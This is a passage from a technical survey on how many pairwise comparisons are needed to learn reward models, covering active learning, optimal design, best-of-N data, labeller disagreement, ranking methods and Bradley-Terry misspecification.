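A multi-index reward depends on several projections, r(x) = s(θ₁·x, …, θ_p·x). The theory of multi-index models matters even for a single-index reward, because the answer to a comparison depends on both θ·x_A and θ·x_B. Most of that theory treats the hidden directions as unrelated, but here both projections use the same θ, which lowers the threshold. If the two brackets in the factorisation above involved unrelated directions, the threshold would be π²/4 ≈ 2.47 instead of 1.23.

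*Fundamental computational limits of weak learnability in high-dimensional multi-index models* (Troiani, Dandi and colleagues, 2024) classifies directions by how AMP learns them from ratings or other labels. AMP learns trivial directions in one step at any α above zero, easy directions only above a critical α, and hard directions at no fixed α. If the label is the sign of a product of three projections (a parity), all the directions are hard, because no single projection or pair of projections is correlated with the label. However, learning one direction may make others easier to learn.

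Suppose z₁ measures accuracy, z₂ measures detail, and the reward is z₁ + z₁z₂, so that detail helps an accurate answer and harms an inaccurate one. With exact ratings, a student can find both directions at once, since the average of r²·z₂ is 2. It can't do this with comparisons, because reversing the sign of z₁ in both answers reverses the expected pick, which cancels any first-order signal about θ₂. Once the student knows something about θ₁, it can tell which answers detail should help, and can then learn θ₂.

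*The Generative Leap* (Damian, Lee and Bruna, 2025) extends the generative exponent to such sequences by taking the largest exponent in the chain. If this exponent is k*, low-degree polynomial methods need on the order of d^(k*/2) examples, and an algorithm that doesn't know the link in advance succeeds with that many or order d, whichever is larger. Learning a parity of three projections needs order d^1.5 examples. Polynomials and networks of ReLU units (which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise) have an exponent of at most 2, so order d examples are enough if the number of hidden directions stays fixed. To apply this to comparisons, one would have to compute the exponent of the labeller's choice, which can differ from that of the reward.

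*Optimal Spectral Transitions in High-Dimensional Multi-Index Models* (Defilippis, Dandi and colleagues, 2025) shows that simpler methods can start to recover the hidden directions at the same threshold as AMP, using the leading eigenvector of specially built matrices. When there is more than one hidden direction, it is unproven whether AMP itself can start to recover them at this threshold from a random start. Troiani and colleagues expect it to do so in about log d rounds, and their simulations support this.

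### Teachers that are neural networks

The most studied neural teacher is the committee machine, which sums p units of the same form: r(x) = (1/√p)·[σ(θ₁·x) + … + σ(θ_p·x)]. With little data, a student can at best learn what the units have in common and approximate the teacher with p copies of one unit. Above a certain sample ratio, it can begin to distinguish the units, a transition physicists call specialisation.

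Defilippis and colleagues show that the noise sensitivity exponent β also controls specialisation in wide networks. When a student learns one unit, the other p − 1 units act like Gaussian noise, so the signal-to-noise ratio is about 1/p. Exhaustive search can specialise once α is slightly above p. For even activation functions, they prove that AMP needs α of order p^β. For other activation functions, they use methods from physics and assume a symmetry among the units. They predict that AMP specialises when α is of order p if β = 1, but stays unspecialised at least until α reaches order p^1.5 if β is larger.

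The choice of activation function therefore matters, since ReLU has β = 1 and tanh has β = 2. With 100 tanh units, exhaustive search would need a little over 100 ratings per feature, whereas AMP would need at least on the order of 1,000. AMP would need on the order of 10,000 if the p^β law holds here too, which Defilippis and colleagues leave open. With comparisons, activation functions with β = 2 should do even worse. Because tanh has no even powers, AMP's requirement rises from order p² to order p³, by the same calculation as for He₄.

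In 2019 Aubin and colleagues made a related prediction for yes-or-no labels. They studied a teacher that outputs the majority vote of p units, each of which outputs a sign. They predicted that specialisation was statistically possible with α of order p, but it appeared to be computationally hard.

*Learning sum of diverse features* (2024) uses statistical queries to study teachers that are sums of many units. When the errors in the query answers are random rather than adversarial, the lower bound for learning a single unit also applies to learning the sum.

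### Error rates for deep reward models

Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, do study comparisons, and they assume almost nothing about the form of the reward. Labellers compare a finite set of possible answers to each prompt, under the Bradley-Terry model or one of several alternatives. The reward only has to be smooth in its d inputs, with roughly b bounded derivatives. If every pair of answers is sufficiently connected through comparisons, a deep ReLU network fitted by maximum likelihood to N comparisons has a squared error of order

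N^(−b/(d+2b)),

up to logarithms and a factor that is polynomial in d. With ten inputs and b = 2, halving this bound takes 128 times as much data. With the 768 features of the small GPT-2 it would take about 10¹¹⁶ times as much. General smoothness is thus far too weak an assumption to explain why reward models work at all in high dimension. A single hidden direction is a much stronger one, and it brings the requirement down to order d or a modest power of d.

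Luo and colleagues also bound the regret, the average true reward lost by picking the answer with the highest estimated score. A good choice needs less than a good estimate if the best answer usually wins clearly. Their margin condition makes this precise: the share of prompts on which the best answer beats a given rival with probability at most 1/2 + t must be no more than a constant times t^(a/(1−a)). The number a lies between 0 and 1, and a larger a means clearer preferences. The regret is then at most of order

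(squared error)^(1/(3−2a)).

The power in Luo and colleagues' bound rises from 1/3 without the condition to nearly 1 when preferences are very clear. But 1/3 is lower than it needs to be. Picking the wrong answer loses at most the sum of the errors in the two scores, so the regret is at most about the square root of the squared error, a power of 1/2. Their bound improves on this only when a exceeds 1/2. Treating prompts with small and large gaps separately gives a power of 1/(2−a), which is better than theirs for every a below 1.

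In their experiments, each prompt had ten inputs and two possible answers, and the reward was a sine wave along one hidden direction of the transformed inputs. They trained networks of widths from 4 to 4,096 and depths from 3 to 13 on 16,384 simulated comparisons, with 50 repetitions. Regret fell and then rose as the networks grew, and a broad range of sizes gave close to the lowest regret. In a second experiment, they made between 10% and 80% of the comparisons ambiguous by drawing the choice probability at random between 40% and 60%. More ambiguity led to higher regret and more variation between runs.

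Luo and colleagues assume that training finds the network with the highest likelihood, and they do not analyse optimisation. Their theorem therefore would not reveal a gap between exhaustive search and fast methods, like the one for the link z²·e^(−z²).

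## Does choosing the questions reduce the number of answers needed?

Random comparisons become less informative as the student learns. With an error-free labeller and Gaussian weights, a new random pair provides 0.73 bits of information after one comparison per feature, about 0.14 bits after ten, and 0.014 after a hundred. By then the student is unsure only about pairs with nearly equal rewards, which random sampling seldom produces. Active learning instead chooses the pairs, usually based on earlier answers.

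### Questions that halve the remaining candidates

An error-free answer rules out every reward function on one side of a plane. If the plane splits the remaining candidates in half, the answer provides a full bit of information. A pair that the learner's current estimate scores equally comes close to this even split.

To halve the error, the student must halve the width of the remaining region in each of d directions, which divides its volume by 2^d. That takes d questions that each halve the volume, or one per feature. With α comparisons per feature, the error can therefore fall as fast as 2^(−α), compared with 1/α for random pairs. Getting only 1% of new pairs wrong takes about 44 random comparisons per feature, but as few as 5 chosen ones.

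Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed a way to find such questions in 1992, called query by committee. *Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers* (2011) describes a simple version:

1. Draw a random pair of answers.
2. Draw two rewards at random from those that agree with every pick so far.
3. Ask the labeller about the pair only if the two rewards rank it differently.

Freund and colleagues proved in 1997 that, under some assumptions, query by committee needs exponentially fewer labels than random selection. According to *QBDC* (2015), the 1992 paper on query by committee found an error proportional to e^(−αI), where I is the information gained per question. For Gaussian features, a pair that splits a committee of two carries about 0.75 bits once the learner is accurate. Perfect halving gains 1 bit per answer, so query by committee needs about a third more answers.

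The labeller answers few questions, but the computer must search many pairs to find them. When the student's error is 0.1%, two random candidates disagree on only one pair in about 700. *Learning from Minimum Entropy Queries in a Large Committee Machine* notes that the search time grows exponentially with the number of examples already learned. It proposes constructing the questions directly, and finds that the error also decays exponentially for a large committee machine, a neural teacher of the kind described in the previous section.

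Choosing the questions helps less when each weight is +1 or −1. Random pairs stay fairly informative up to the jump, so questions that halve the remaining candidates could lower the statistical threshold only from 1.249 to 1.

### Mistakes on close calls cancel most of the gain

When some answers are flipped at random, the error still falls exponentially with the number of chosen comparisons, but more slowly. If a third of all answers are wrong regardless of the pair being compared, a question that halves the remaining possibilities yields 0.082 bits of information instead of one. Reaching an error of 1% then takes at least 61 chosen comparisons per feature, compared with about 620 random ones.

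Bradley-Terry noise reduces the benefit of choosing questions much more, because halving questions are near-ties, which the labeller answers almost at random. The Fisher information in a pick, p(1 − p), is at most 0.25, and random pairs average 0.207 if score differences have a standard deviation of one. Choosing only near-ties therefore saves at most 17% of the comparisons. For large α, the squared error per weight falls from 4.8/α to 4/α. The van Trees inequality, a Bayesian version of the usual lower bound on variance, implies that no adaptive choice of pairs can do better if the difference vectors keep the same average squared length.

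The table gives the comparisons needed per feature.

| Error on new pairs | Error-free labeller, random pairs | Error-free labeller, halving questions | Bradley-Terry labeller, random pairs | Bradley-Terry labeller, best-chosen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 44 | 5 | 4,900 | 4,100 |
| 0.1% | 440 | 8 | 490,000 | 410,000 |

Choosing the questions helps more when one answer in a random pair usually scores much higher than the other. If score differences have a standard deviation of five, so that the labeller prefers the lower-scoring answer in 11% of random pairs, near-ties carry about 3.3 times as much information as random pairs. It also helps to pair answers that have similar scores but very different features. Doubling the length of the difference vector while keeping the scores tied cuts the number of comparisons needed to a quarter, provided that people judge very dissimilar answers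 as reliably as similar ones.

### Choosing from a fixed pool

Developers usually can't construct a pair with an arbitrary difference vector, because they would have to write two texts with exactly the right features. Instead, they choose pairs from answers they already have. *Large Deviations for the Perceptron Model and Consequences for Active Learning* (Cui, Saglietti and Zdeborová, 2019) examines how much choosing from a pool can help when the pool consists of random Gaussian vectors and the labeller makes no errors.

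Cui and colleagues measure a subset of the pool by the volume of candidate rewards that agree with its labels. Most subsets of a given size leave almost the same volume, but an exponentially small fraction leave much less. They use the replica method to calculate the logarithm of the number of subsets that leave each volume, divided by the dimension. The smallest volume for which this quantity is positive is the limit for any selection strategy. The calculation has no proof, and it assumes replica symmetry, which they expect may fail for the most extreme subsets.

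For pools of 3, 10 and 100 pairs per feature, the best small subsets leave nearly as small a volume of candidates as the whole pool. But nobody can find these subsets without knowing the answers, because they contain many surprising ones. An answer that the student thought had a 10% chance rules out 90% of the candidates. A student who doesn't know the answers in advance can't select the surprising ones, so it gains at most one bit per question on average.

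Even under the halving limit, choosing the questions could greatly reduce the number of answers needed. Solving the equations for the volume left by the full pool shows that 3.6 questions per feature, each halving the remaining volume, could supply as much information as a pool of 10 random pairs per feature, and 6.9 could supply as much as a pool of 100. Once the volume reaches what the full pool would leave, more answers from that pool can't reduce it further.

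Cui and colleagues tested practical methods on simulated data with 2,000 features. Their own method, AL-AMP, repeats three steps:

1. Run approximate message passing on the pairs labelled so far.
2. Use the resulting means and variances to predict the label of every remaining pair.
3. Ask for the labels of the 20 pairs with the least certain predictions.

AL-AMP followed the halving limit closely for pools of 3 and 10 pairs per feature. At that limit, about 7,200 answers could replace the 20,000 in the larger pool. A simpler method came fairly close to AL-AMP by fitting logistic regression and asking about the pairs with the smallest predicted score difference. Small committees trained by gradient descent did worse, and adding members hardly helped, probably because the members covered too little of the remaining region. Choosing the pairs makes the labelled data correlated, so the usual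 guarantees for approximate message passing don't apply, although its predictions agreed with the simulations.

Refitting after every answer takes a lot of computation. For this kind of selection, Cui and colleagues put the total at around d³ operations. Asking 20 questions at a time made it 20 times faster with a negligible loss of accuracy.

### Which guarantees require choosing the pairs?

Random Gaussian pairs vary in every direction, so they eventually determine a linear reward, but the pairs in real datasets may not. In *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) study what can be guaranteed when the pairs come from an unknown distribution and what changes when the student can choose them. Their reward has m features between 0 and 1, with non-negative weights that sum to one. They treat predicting the true order of new pairs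 and recovering the weights as separate goals.

When the pairs are given rather than chosen and the labels have no noise, on the order of (m + log(1/δ))/ε comparisons are enough to ensure, with probability 1 − δ, that at most a share ε of new pairs is misordered. This holds for any distribution of pairs. If the labeller's choice curve is continuous at a tie, as it is under Bradley-Terry, no efficient guarantee holds for every distribution. The counterexample is a dataset with only one pair, whose scores are so close that the labeller picks almost at random. The error measure counts every misordered pair equally, even though a mistake on such a close pair may matter little in practice.

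Ge and colleagues recover a positive result by restricting the distribution. Its density must be neither too concentrated nor too thin near the centre in any three-dimensional projection, and large values must be exponentially rare. They also assume the Tsybakov condition, which limits the share of pairs that the labeller decides almost at random. Under these assumptions, a number of comparisons polynomial in m and 1/ε is enough. The result covers both the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone-Mosteller models.

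If the learner cannot choose the pairs and the labeller's choices have no noise, recovering the weights can be impossible with any amount of data. Suppose that in every pair one answer is better on all m features. Since no weight is negative, the labeller always picks that answer, whatever the weights are. A labeller who cares only about accuracy and one who cares only about tone would therefore make the same choices. For at least one of them, any method has a squared error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

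A Bradley-Terry labeller's mistakes can provide the missing information. Ge and colleagues extend the maximum-likelihood guarantee of Zhu and colleagues to other choice curves that satisfy a curvature condition. They also require the difference vectors to vary by at least a fixed amount in every direction in order to bound the Euclidean distance between the estimated and true weights.

If the student can construct items with any features it wants, it can find the m reward weights by binary search. For each of m − 1 directions, it repeatedly asks about a pair whose difference vector defines a plane through the middle of the region of weights still possible, and keeps the half that agrees with the answer. On the order of m·log(√m/ε) error-free answers bring the estimate within a distance ε of the true weights. With ten features and ε = 0.01, 72 questions are enough.

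When answers are noisy, the method repeats each question many times and takes the majority vote. If the vote is nearly tied, the true weights must lie close to the plane, so the search in that direction can stop. This takes many repetitions because the last questions in each direction are near-ties. For ten features and ε = 0.01, the Bradley-Terry labeller picks the better answer in the hardest of these questions only about 50.08% of the time, so one such question needs on the order of a million repetitions.

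Ge and colleagues' proof doesn't support their conclusion that their method has a much better bound than the passive fit under Bradley-Terry noise. Their stated total omits the number of different questions, which must be multiplied by the number of times each is repeated, a number that grows as m/ε². The product is of order m²/ε², up to logarithms, whereas the maximum-likelihood fit needs order m/ε² answers when the given pairs cover all directions well. Choosing the pairs guarantees that coverage, which is an advantage at any noise level, but the exponential saving holds only for the error-free labeller.

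### Optimal design

A question can be uninformative even when the student predicts that both answers are equally likely. The student's estimates of the relevant weights may already be accurate, so that the answer is uncertain only because the labeller is noisy. Optimal design chooses pairs by how much they reduce uncertainty about the weights. The D-optimal version minimises the determinant of the estimate's covariance matrix, and so minimises the volume of the region of plausible weights.

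If M is the Fisher information matrix of the comparisons so far, adding a pair with difference vector x multiplies its determinant by

1 + p(1 − p) · xᵀM⁻¹x.

Suppose the student estimates a weight of 0.2 on length and 1 on politeness, and has information of 100 about the length weight and 4 about the politeness weight. A pair that differs by two units of length has a predicted pick probability of 60%, and asking about it raises the determinant by 1%. A pair that differs by two units of politeness is more predictable, with a pick probability of 88%, but asking about it raises the determinant by 10.5%.

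*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) chooses the labeller as well as the pair. Each labeller has a rationality β for each type of prompt, which multiplies the score difference in the Bradley-Terry formula. The factor p(1 − p) in the information from an answer then becomes β²p(1 − p), so the most reliable labeller is not always the best one to ask. For a near-tie, doubling β makes the answer four times as informative, but for a three-point gap, a labeller with β = 1 provides about 4.6 times as much information as one with β = 2, because the second labeller almost never makes a mistake.

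Liu and colleagues prove that, as the number of answers grows, the covariance matrix of their estimator has the smallest possible determinant, assuming that the rationalities are known. Some earlier designs left out the factor p(1 − p), so they could favour pairs whose answer was nearly certain. The expected reward lost by the resulting policy shrinks as 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors, where T is the number of answers. Comparisons collected in advance give the same rate, so the theorem doesn't show that choosing the questions gives a faster one. Liu and colleagues report that their method estimated rewards and selected responses better than the baselines on several preference datasets, including one that identifies individual annotators.

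The determinant formula also saves computing time. With 4,096 features, evaluating xᵀM⁻¹x takes about 17 million multiplications per candidate pair, while computing a new determinant takes over 20 billion. Other approaches are harder to scale. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) describes a method by Bertsimas and O'Hair that allows for a limited number of wrong answers by adding a yes-or-no variable for each past answer. Choosing a question then requires solving a mixed-integer optimisation problem, which can take exponential time.

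### Asking for the best of several answers

Developers can also change the form of the question. They commonly generate N answers, ask for the best, and store it with one of the others as a single comparison. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, analyse what a reward model learns from such pairs when the best answer is always chosen correctly.

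The cleanest case pairs the best answer with a fresh random one. When each individual answer is rare, the fitted reward approaches

(N − 1) · ln F(answer) + constant,

where F is the share of generated answers that score no higher. This preserves the true ranking but replaces the original score gaps with gaps that depend on percentiles. Between an answer at the 90th percentile and the median answer, the fitted gap is 1.8 points for N = 4 and 8.8 points for N = 16. Larger gaps tolerate larger estimation errors, so the order is easier to learn.

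But as N grows, more of the winners come from the very best answers, so the data contain fewer comparisons between middling ones. The connectivity measure from the first section can then shrink exponentially in N. In simulations, a large N gave higher accuracy with few pairs, but N = 2 matched or beat larger values with 8,192 pairs or more. At 131,072 pairs, its lead over N = 8 reached 10 percentage points.

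Pukdee and colleagues also trained linear rewards on frozen features of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with another reward model as the labeller. With N = 16, 2,048 pairs gave the same accuracy as 8,192 ordinary pairs. If people find the best of 16 by comparing two answers at a time, each choice takes 15 comparisons, or 30,720 in total. (The paper counts log₂ N comparisons per choice, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament, which is smaller than the number of matches.) Best-of-16 saves human effort only if choosing from the whole set takes less work than four ordinary comparisons, which seems more plausible for images than for long texts.

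Accuracy also depends on which answers are generated. The fitted reward gap between two answers grows with the share of generated answers that fall between them in quality. In a test on safety data with N = 4, generating more low-scoring answers improved accuracy, while generating more high-scoring ones substantially reduced it. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to the mediocre answers that separate harmful responses from acceptable ones.

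Some quantities can't be learned from pairwise comparisons. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) studies a population in which each person's scores for the items are drawn from a joint Gaussian distribution. Suppose all items have the same average score, so every pair splits 50-50. If the scores for three items are independent, each item is the favourite of a third of the population. If two of the items are near-duplicates that the same people like, the third is the favourite of half. Pairwise comparisons can't distinguish these two cases, but asking people for their favourite of the three can.

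Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that best-of-three choices identify all the averages and correlations, up to a shift and scale that choices cannot reveal. Their estimator needs on the order of k²/ε² observations for k items and accuracy ε, up to logarithms, and a lower bound shows this scaling is nearly optimal. The upper bound on the number of observations also contains a factor of γ^(−24), where γ is the smallest probability of any ordering of three items. Since γ is at most 1/6, this factor is at least 4.7 × 10¹⁸, so the theorem gives no usable estimate of the sample size.

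In one simulation with strong correlations and equal averages, the model predicted a person's choice between two items from their ranking of four others. It was 79% accurate when trained on best-of-three choices and 50% accurate when trained on pairs. The gains on real data were much smaller. On a dataset in which every person ranked the same sushi items, the best-of-three model was 68% accurate, compared with 66% for a standard model without correlations. On film ratings, the two models were usually about equally accurate.

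### Ratings or comparisons?

A comparison discards the strength of a preference. Suppose a labeller forms a noisy impression of the score difference and reports only its sign. The sign keeps 64% of the Fisher information in that impression for a near-tie, but only 13% when the true gap is twice the standard deviation of the noise. Numerical ratings would therefore be most useful for pairs with large gaps, if people could report their impressions accurately and on a consistent scale.

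*Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares fitting a reward to existing ratings with fitting it to the differences between ratings of answers to the same prompt. If some prompts receive lower ratings for every answer, this shift could bias a fit to the ratings themselves, and taking differences removes it. But taking differences also discards useful information when the ratings are reliable across prompts and the answers to each prompt are much alike. For linear rewards, neither method always has the smaller error.

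Lee and colleagues tested both methods on 800 training prompts, using ratings from three existing reward models instead of people. They measured how much reward the system lost by choosing the answer with the highest estimated score. With 64 or more rated answers per prompt, fitting differences lost less reward under all three models. With 512, it lost 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0% less. These results are for numerical differences fitted with a squared loss, and Lee and colleagues leave open whether the same trade-off exists for Bradley-Terry comparisons.

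## What if people disagree or do not answer as the model assumes?

The results so far assume that all comparisons come from one reward function. Suppose instead that half of the labellers have the linear reward w and the other half have −w. One half likes long answers, for example, and the other half dislikes them just as much. If the dataset doesn't record who gave which answer, the probability that a random labeller prefers A is

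½ · 1/(1 + e^(−u)) + ½ · 1/(1 + e^u) = ½, where u = ⟨w, x⟩.

This holds for every pair, so each answer is a coin flip unrelated to the two texts. Even a million such answers contain no information about w, and repeating a question doesn't help.

### Linking the answers of one person

Two answers from the same person do carry information. If the score differences of the two pairs are u₁ and u₂, the product of the answers averages tanh(u₁/2)·tanh(u₂/2) in both groups, because switching groups changes the sign of both factors. The learner can therefore find w up to its sign. That is enough to describe the population, since the two groups' rewards are w and −w.

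This second-order signal resembles the one for even rewards in the section on nonlinear rewards, and the same calculation gives the point at which approximate message passing (AMP) starts to do better than guessing. If each person answers m questions, with m fixed as the number of features grows, AMP needs

1 / ((m − 1)·c⁴) answers per feature.

Here c is the average forward step of the adding-up rule. It is 0.80 for error-free labellers and 0.41 for Bradley-Terry labellers whose score differences have a standard deviation of one. The table applies this to 4,096 features.

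| Answers per person | Error-free labellers | Bradley-Terry labellers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no number suffices | no number suffices |
| 2 | 10,100 answers from 5,050 people | 140,000 answers from 70,000 people |
| 10 | 1,120 answers from 112 people | 15,600 answers from 1,560 people |

Asking fewer people more questions each therefore greatly reduces the data needed, provided the dataset has an identifier for each labeller. Choosing the best of three options also links judgements, because it implies two comparisons by the same person.

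If the groups differ in size, unlinked answers do contain a signal, but it reflects the larger group's reward. With a 60:40 split, the signal is a fifth as strong as it would be if everyone agreed, so the adding-up rule needs 25 times as many comparisons to reach a given overlap with that reward.

### Groups that partly agree

Most disagreements are only partial. If the two groups' rewards have equal length and are at right angles to each other, again with a 60:40 split between the groups, the adding-up rule converges to the weighted average of the two rewards. Its overlap tends to 0.83 with the larger group's reward and 0.55 with the smaller group's. More data can't raise either limit.

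Zhang, Mondelli and Venkataramanan (2022), in *Precise Asymptotics for Spectral Methods in Mixed Generalized Linear Models*, prove that this ceiling applies to every estimator that adds up input vectors weighted by a function of the label. They also analyse a spectral method, which adds up the matrices xxᵀ with such weights and takes the leading eigenvectors. Its estimates are uninformative below a certain sample ratio, but their overlap with each reward tends to 1 as data accumulate. The paper's worked examples have numerical labels, and the method doesn't work on ordinary comparisons. Swapping A and B flips the label but leaves xxᵀ unchanged, so the average of xxᵀ is the same for both labels.

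A learner can still separate the groups in two stages. It first learns the average reward, then looks for pairs on which that average predicts a clear winner but the labellers split. By the staged-learning argument in the section on nonlinear rewards, this should take a number of comparisons proportional to d. If the learner can choose the questions, it can also find disputed pairs by asking the same question repeatedly. *Recovery of sparse linear classifiers from mixture of responses* (2020) considers repeating a question until both groups have almost certainly answered it. The main difficulty is then working out which answers to different questions came from the same group.

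When only a few features matter, disagreement can open a large gap between the best method and fast ones. Arpino and Venkataramanan (2023), in *Statistical-Computational Tradeoffs in Mixed Sparse Linear Regression*, study two groups whose rewards each depend on k of p features. The labels are numbers with Gaussian noise, and SNR is the ratio of signal variance to noise variance. If the groups are equally large and their rewards are exact opposites, then up to logarithms

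- exhaustive search needs about k/SNR² labels, and
- low-degree polynomials need about k²(SNR + 1)²/SNR².

The second bound requires k to be much smaller than √p. Ignoring constants, with k = 50 relevant features and an SNR of 1, the first bound is 50 labels and the second is 10,000. Between the two bounds, more labels can reduce the running time, which grows exponentially in k²(SNR + 1)²/(n·SNR²), so doubling the number of labels n halves the exponent.

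The gap depends on the exact symmetry. For other pairs of rewards, or groups of unequal size, Arpino and Venkataramanan show that a simple method can detect the signal with about as many labels as a single sparse reward would need, k·log p·(SNR + 1)/SNR, or about 830 in the example. The method keeps the features whose correlation with the labels exceeds a cut-off. Recovering every relevant feature is still hard when equally large groups have exactly opposite weights on a sizeable share of the features that matter to both. People who agree about accuracy but split evenly over length and tone might come close to this case.

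Numerical labels make the fully symmetric problem solvable because y² gives the size of the score difference. One-bit answers don't give this information, so with unlinked comparisons the problem cannot be solved with any amount of computation.

*SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Mixtures of Linear Classifiers* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Sun, 2023) covers one-bit answers from r groups of error-free labellers, with Gaussian inputs in d dimensions. Any statistical-query algorithm has a complexity of d^(poly(1/Δ) · log r), where Δ is the smallest distance between two groups' weight vectors. The exponent therefore grows as the groups become more numerous or more similar. The theorem is about reproducing the distribution of answers, which can be easier than finding the rewards. For example, a coin flip perfectly reproduces the answers of two groups with opposite preferences. There seems to be no published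 sharp threshold for sparse mixtures of one-bit comparisons.

### Ranking a fixed list

Some comparisons concern a fixed list of N items without known features, such as language models on a leaderboard. Each item has its own Bradley-Terry score, and each comparison involves only two of the N unknown scores. As discussed in the first section, the comparisons must connect all the items, directly or through other items.

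When pairs are chosen at random, the last items to be connected to the rest are those that no comparison has yet included. After n comparisons among N items, any given item has been missed with probability about e^(−2n/N), so the expected number of missed items falls below one at n = ½·N·ln N, or about 3,450 comparisons for 1,000 items. The chance that all 1,000 items are connected rises from roughly 8% at 3,000 comparisons to 96% at 5,000.

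The comparisons must connect all the items, directly or through other items, and their arrangement affects how accurate the estimates are. Connecting 1,000 items takes 999 pairs, whether they form a chain, in which each item is compared only with its neighbours, or a hub, in which every item is compared with one reference item. The error in the estimated score gap between the two ends of the chain is the sum of 999 errors, while for any two items in the hub it is the sum of at most two. If the scores are close and every pair gets the same number of comparisons, the variance of the estimated gap between the ends of the chain is about 500 times that between two non-reference items in the hub. For a fixed list of items, a finite maximum-likelihood fit also requires that, however the items are divided into two sets, each set has at least one win over the other.

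Computation is not an obstacle here, because the likelihood is convex, as it is for linear rewards. *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) also reviews a fast random-walk method that attains the optimal sample size. *Low Rank for Rank* (2026), a paper on ranking language models, cites proofs that the maximum-likelihood fit attains the optimal thresholds for identifying the top K items, both exactly and approximately.

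The problem is harder when people give partial orders, such as star ratings with many ties. If a user gives ten answers two stars and ten others one star, the exact likelihood sums over 13 trillion possible rankings. Splitting the ratings into pairs is fast, but the pairs aren't independent, and treating them as independent can give wrong scores even with unlimited data. Khetan and Oh propose a compromise that compares groups of items. Larger groups use more of the information in each rating but take more computation, so a developer with plenty of data can use smaller groups to save time.

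### Dropping the Bradley-Terry curve

The Bradley-Terry model is restrictive even when everyone agrees on the ranking. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, then under the model A must beat C 98.8% of the time. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) replaces Bradley-Terry with a weaker assumption called strong stochastic transitivity. If A ranks above B, then A must do at least as well as B against every opponent. Under this assumption, A could beat C as little as 90% of the time.

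Shah and colleagues prove that, even with this freedom, the best method estimates the whole table of win probabilities at nearly the same rate as in the parametric models. But no one knows how to compute that estimate efficiently.

The simplest fast method ranks items by their number of wins, but it performs badly when two items differ only against a few opponents. Suppose A's chance of winning is 30 percentage points higher than B's against 100 of 10,000 opponents, and the two chances are equal against the rest. If each plays every opponent once, A wins about 30 more games than B, but chance alone produces differences of about 70. In the games against those 100 opponents, chance produces differences of only about 7. Better methods therefore try to find the opponents against which items differ, and the best ones do this by pooling information across many items.

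*Statistical and computational challenges in ranking* (Carpentier and Verzelen, 2025) surveys this work. Mao, Pananjady and Wainwright compared items on blocks of opponents, which improved on counting wins. Pilliat, Carpentier and Verzelen later combined a filter for relevant opponents with a spectral method. The next table converts the survey's rates into the number of random comparisons needed for an average squared error of ε in the win probabilities, ignoring constants and logarithms.

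| Method | Comparisons needed | For 10,000 items and ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible, no known fast algorithm | N/ε | 1 million |
| Filter and spectral method | N/ε^1.2 | 2.5 million |
| Blocks of opponents | N/ε^1.33 | 4.6 million |
| Counting wins | N/ε² | 100 million |

At a fixed accuracy, the remaining gap does not grow with the number of items. It matters mainly when the target error is small.

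It is not known whether the gap is real, and the evidence for it looks weak. Researchers conjectured a similar gap for a more general model, in which experts have a consistent order but the questions they answer may not. Pilliat and colleagues disproved that conjecture with a fast algorithm that achieves the optimal rate. The same algorithm gives the second row of the table. It was designed for the general model, so it doesn't need opponents to have a consistent order. A method that uses that order might close the gap.

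Carpentier and Verzelen give low-degree evidence of a gap for a related task, deciding whether the experts differ at all. But fast ranking turned out to be optimal in the same general model, so the gap for detection is poor evidence of a gap for ranking.

### What the fit learns when Bradley-Terry is wrong

Pooling comparisons from people with different rankings can produce probabilities that no single reward fits. Suppose three equally large groups rank three answers as A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. Two-thirds of people then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

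Pukdee and colleagues show that, with unlimited comparisons, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to such data minimises the average mismatch between the true and predicted choice probabilities, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. As in DPO, the average weights each pair by how often it appears in the dataset. If the three pairs are equally common, all three answers get the same score. If labellers almost never compare C with A, the model matches the other two pairs and ranks A above B and B above C. It then predicts that 80% of people prefer A to C, when only a third do. If a different pair is rare, the ranking changes even though people's preferences are the same.

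Even without a cycle, the top-ranked answer can depend on whether the dataset includes an answer that nobody ranks first. Suppose 60% of people rank A > B > C and 40% rank B > C > A. Most people prefer A to B, so A would come first if the dataset compared only those two. When C is included and all pairs are equally common, the fitted order follows the Borda count, which ranks each answer by its average share of wins. B wins 70% on average and A wins 60%, so B comes first.

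A dataset can also fit the Bradley-Terry model well without reflecting consistent human preferences. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the model holds exactly if, for each prompt, the dataset draws its winners and losers independently. An answer's score is then the natural logarithm of its frequency among winners divided by its frequency among losers. A developer can meet the independence condition by taking every winner from a strong language model and every loser from a weak one. An answer that the strong model is four times as likely to write as the weak one then gets a score of 1.39, whatever people think of it.

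Such a dataset can also have large margins but poor connectivity, the two properties that Pukdee and colleagues find control the number of comparisons needed. Suppose the strong model writes A 49% of the time, B 49% and C 2%, while the weak model writes A 1% of the time, B 1% and C 98%. Relatively few comparisons are needed to learn that A and B are better than C. But only about 1% of pairs compare A with B, so learning which of those two is better takes many more.

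In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) ask whether richer features help when pooled preferences contain cycles. They split a reward model's excess loss into two parts. One comes from features that can't tell certain answers apart, and richer features reduce it. The other comes from disagreements that no single score can represent, and it can grow with richer features, which expose more of these disagreements. In experiments on synthetic data and three preference datasets, the total excess loss was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

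The minimum at an intermediate size must come from something besides the decomposition, such as limited data, imperfect training or restrictions on the reward. If the richer features contain all the information in the poorer ones, a sufficiently flexible reward model can still reproduce the old reward. With unlimited data and perfect fitting, richer features therefore can't raise the lowest possible loss.

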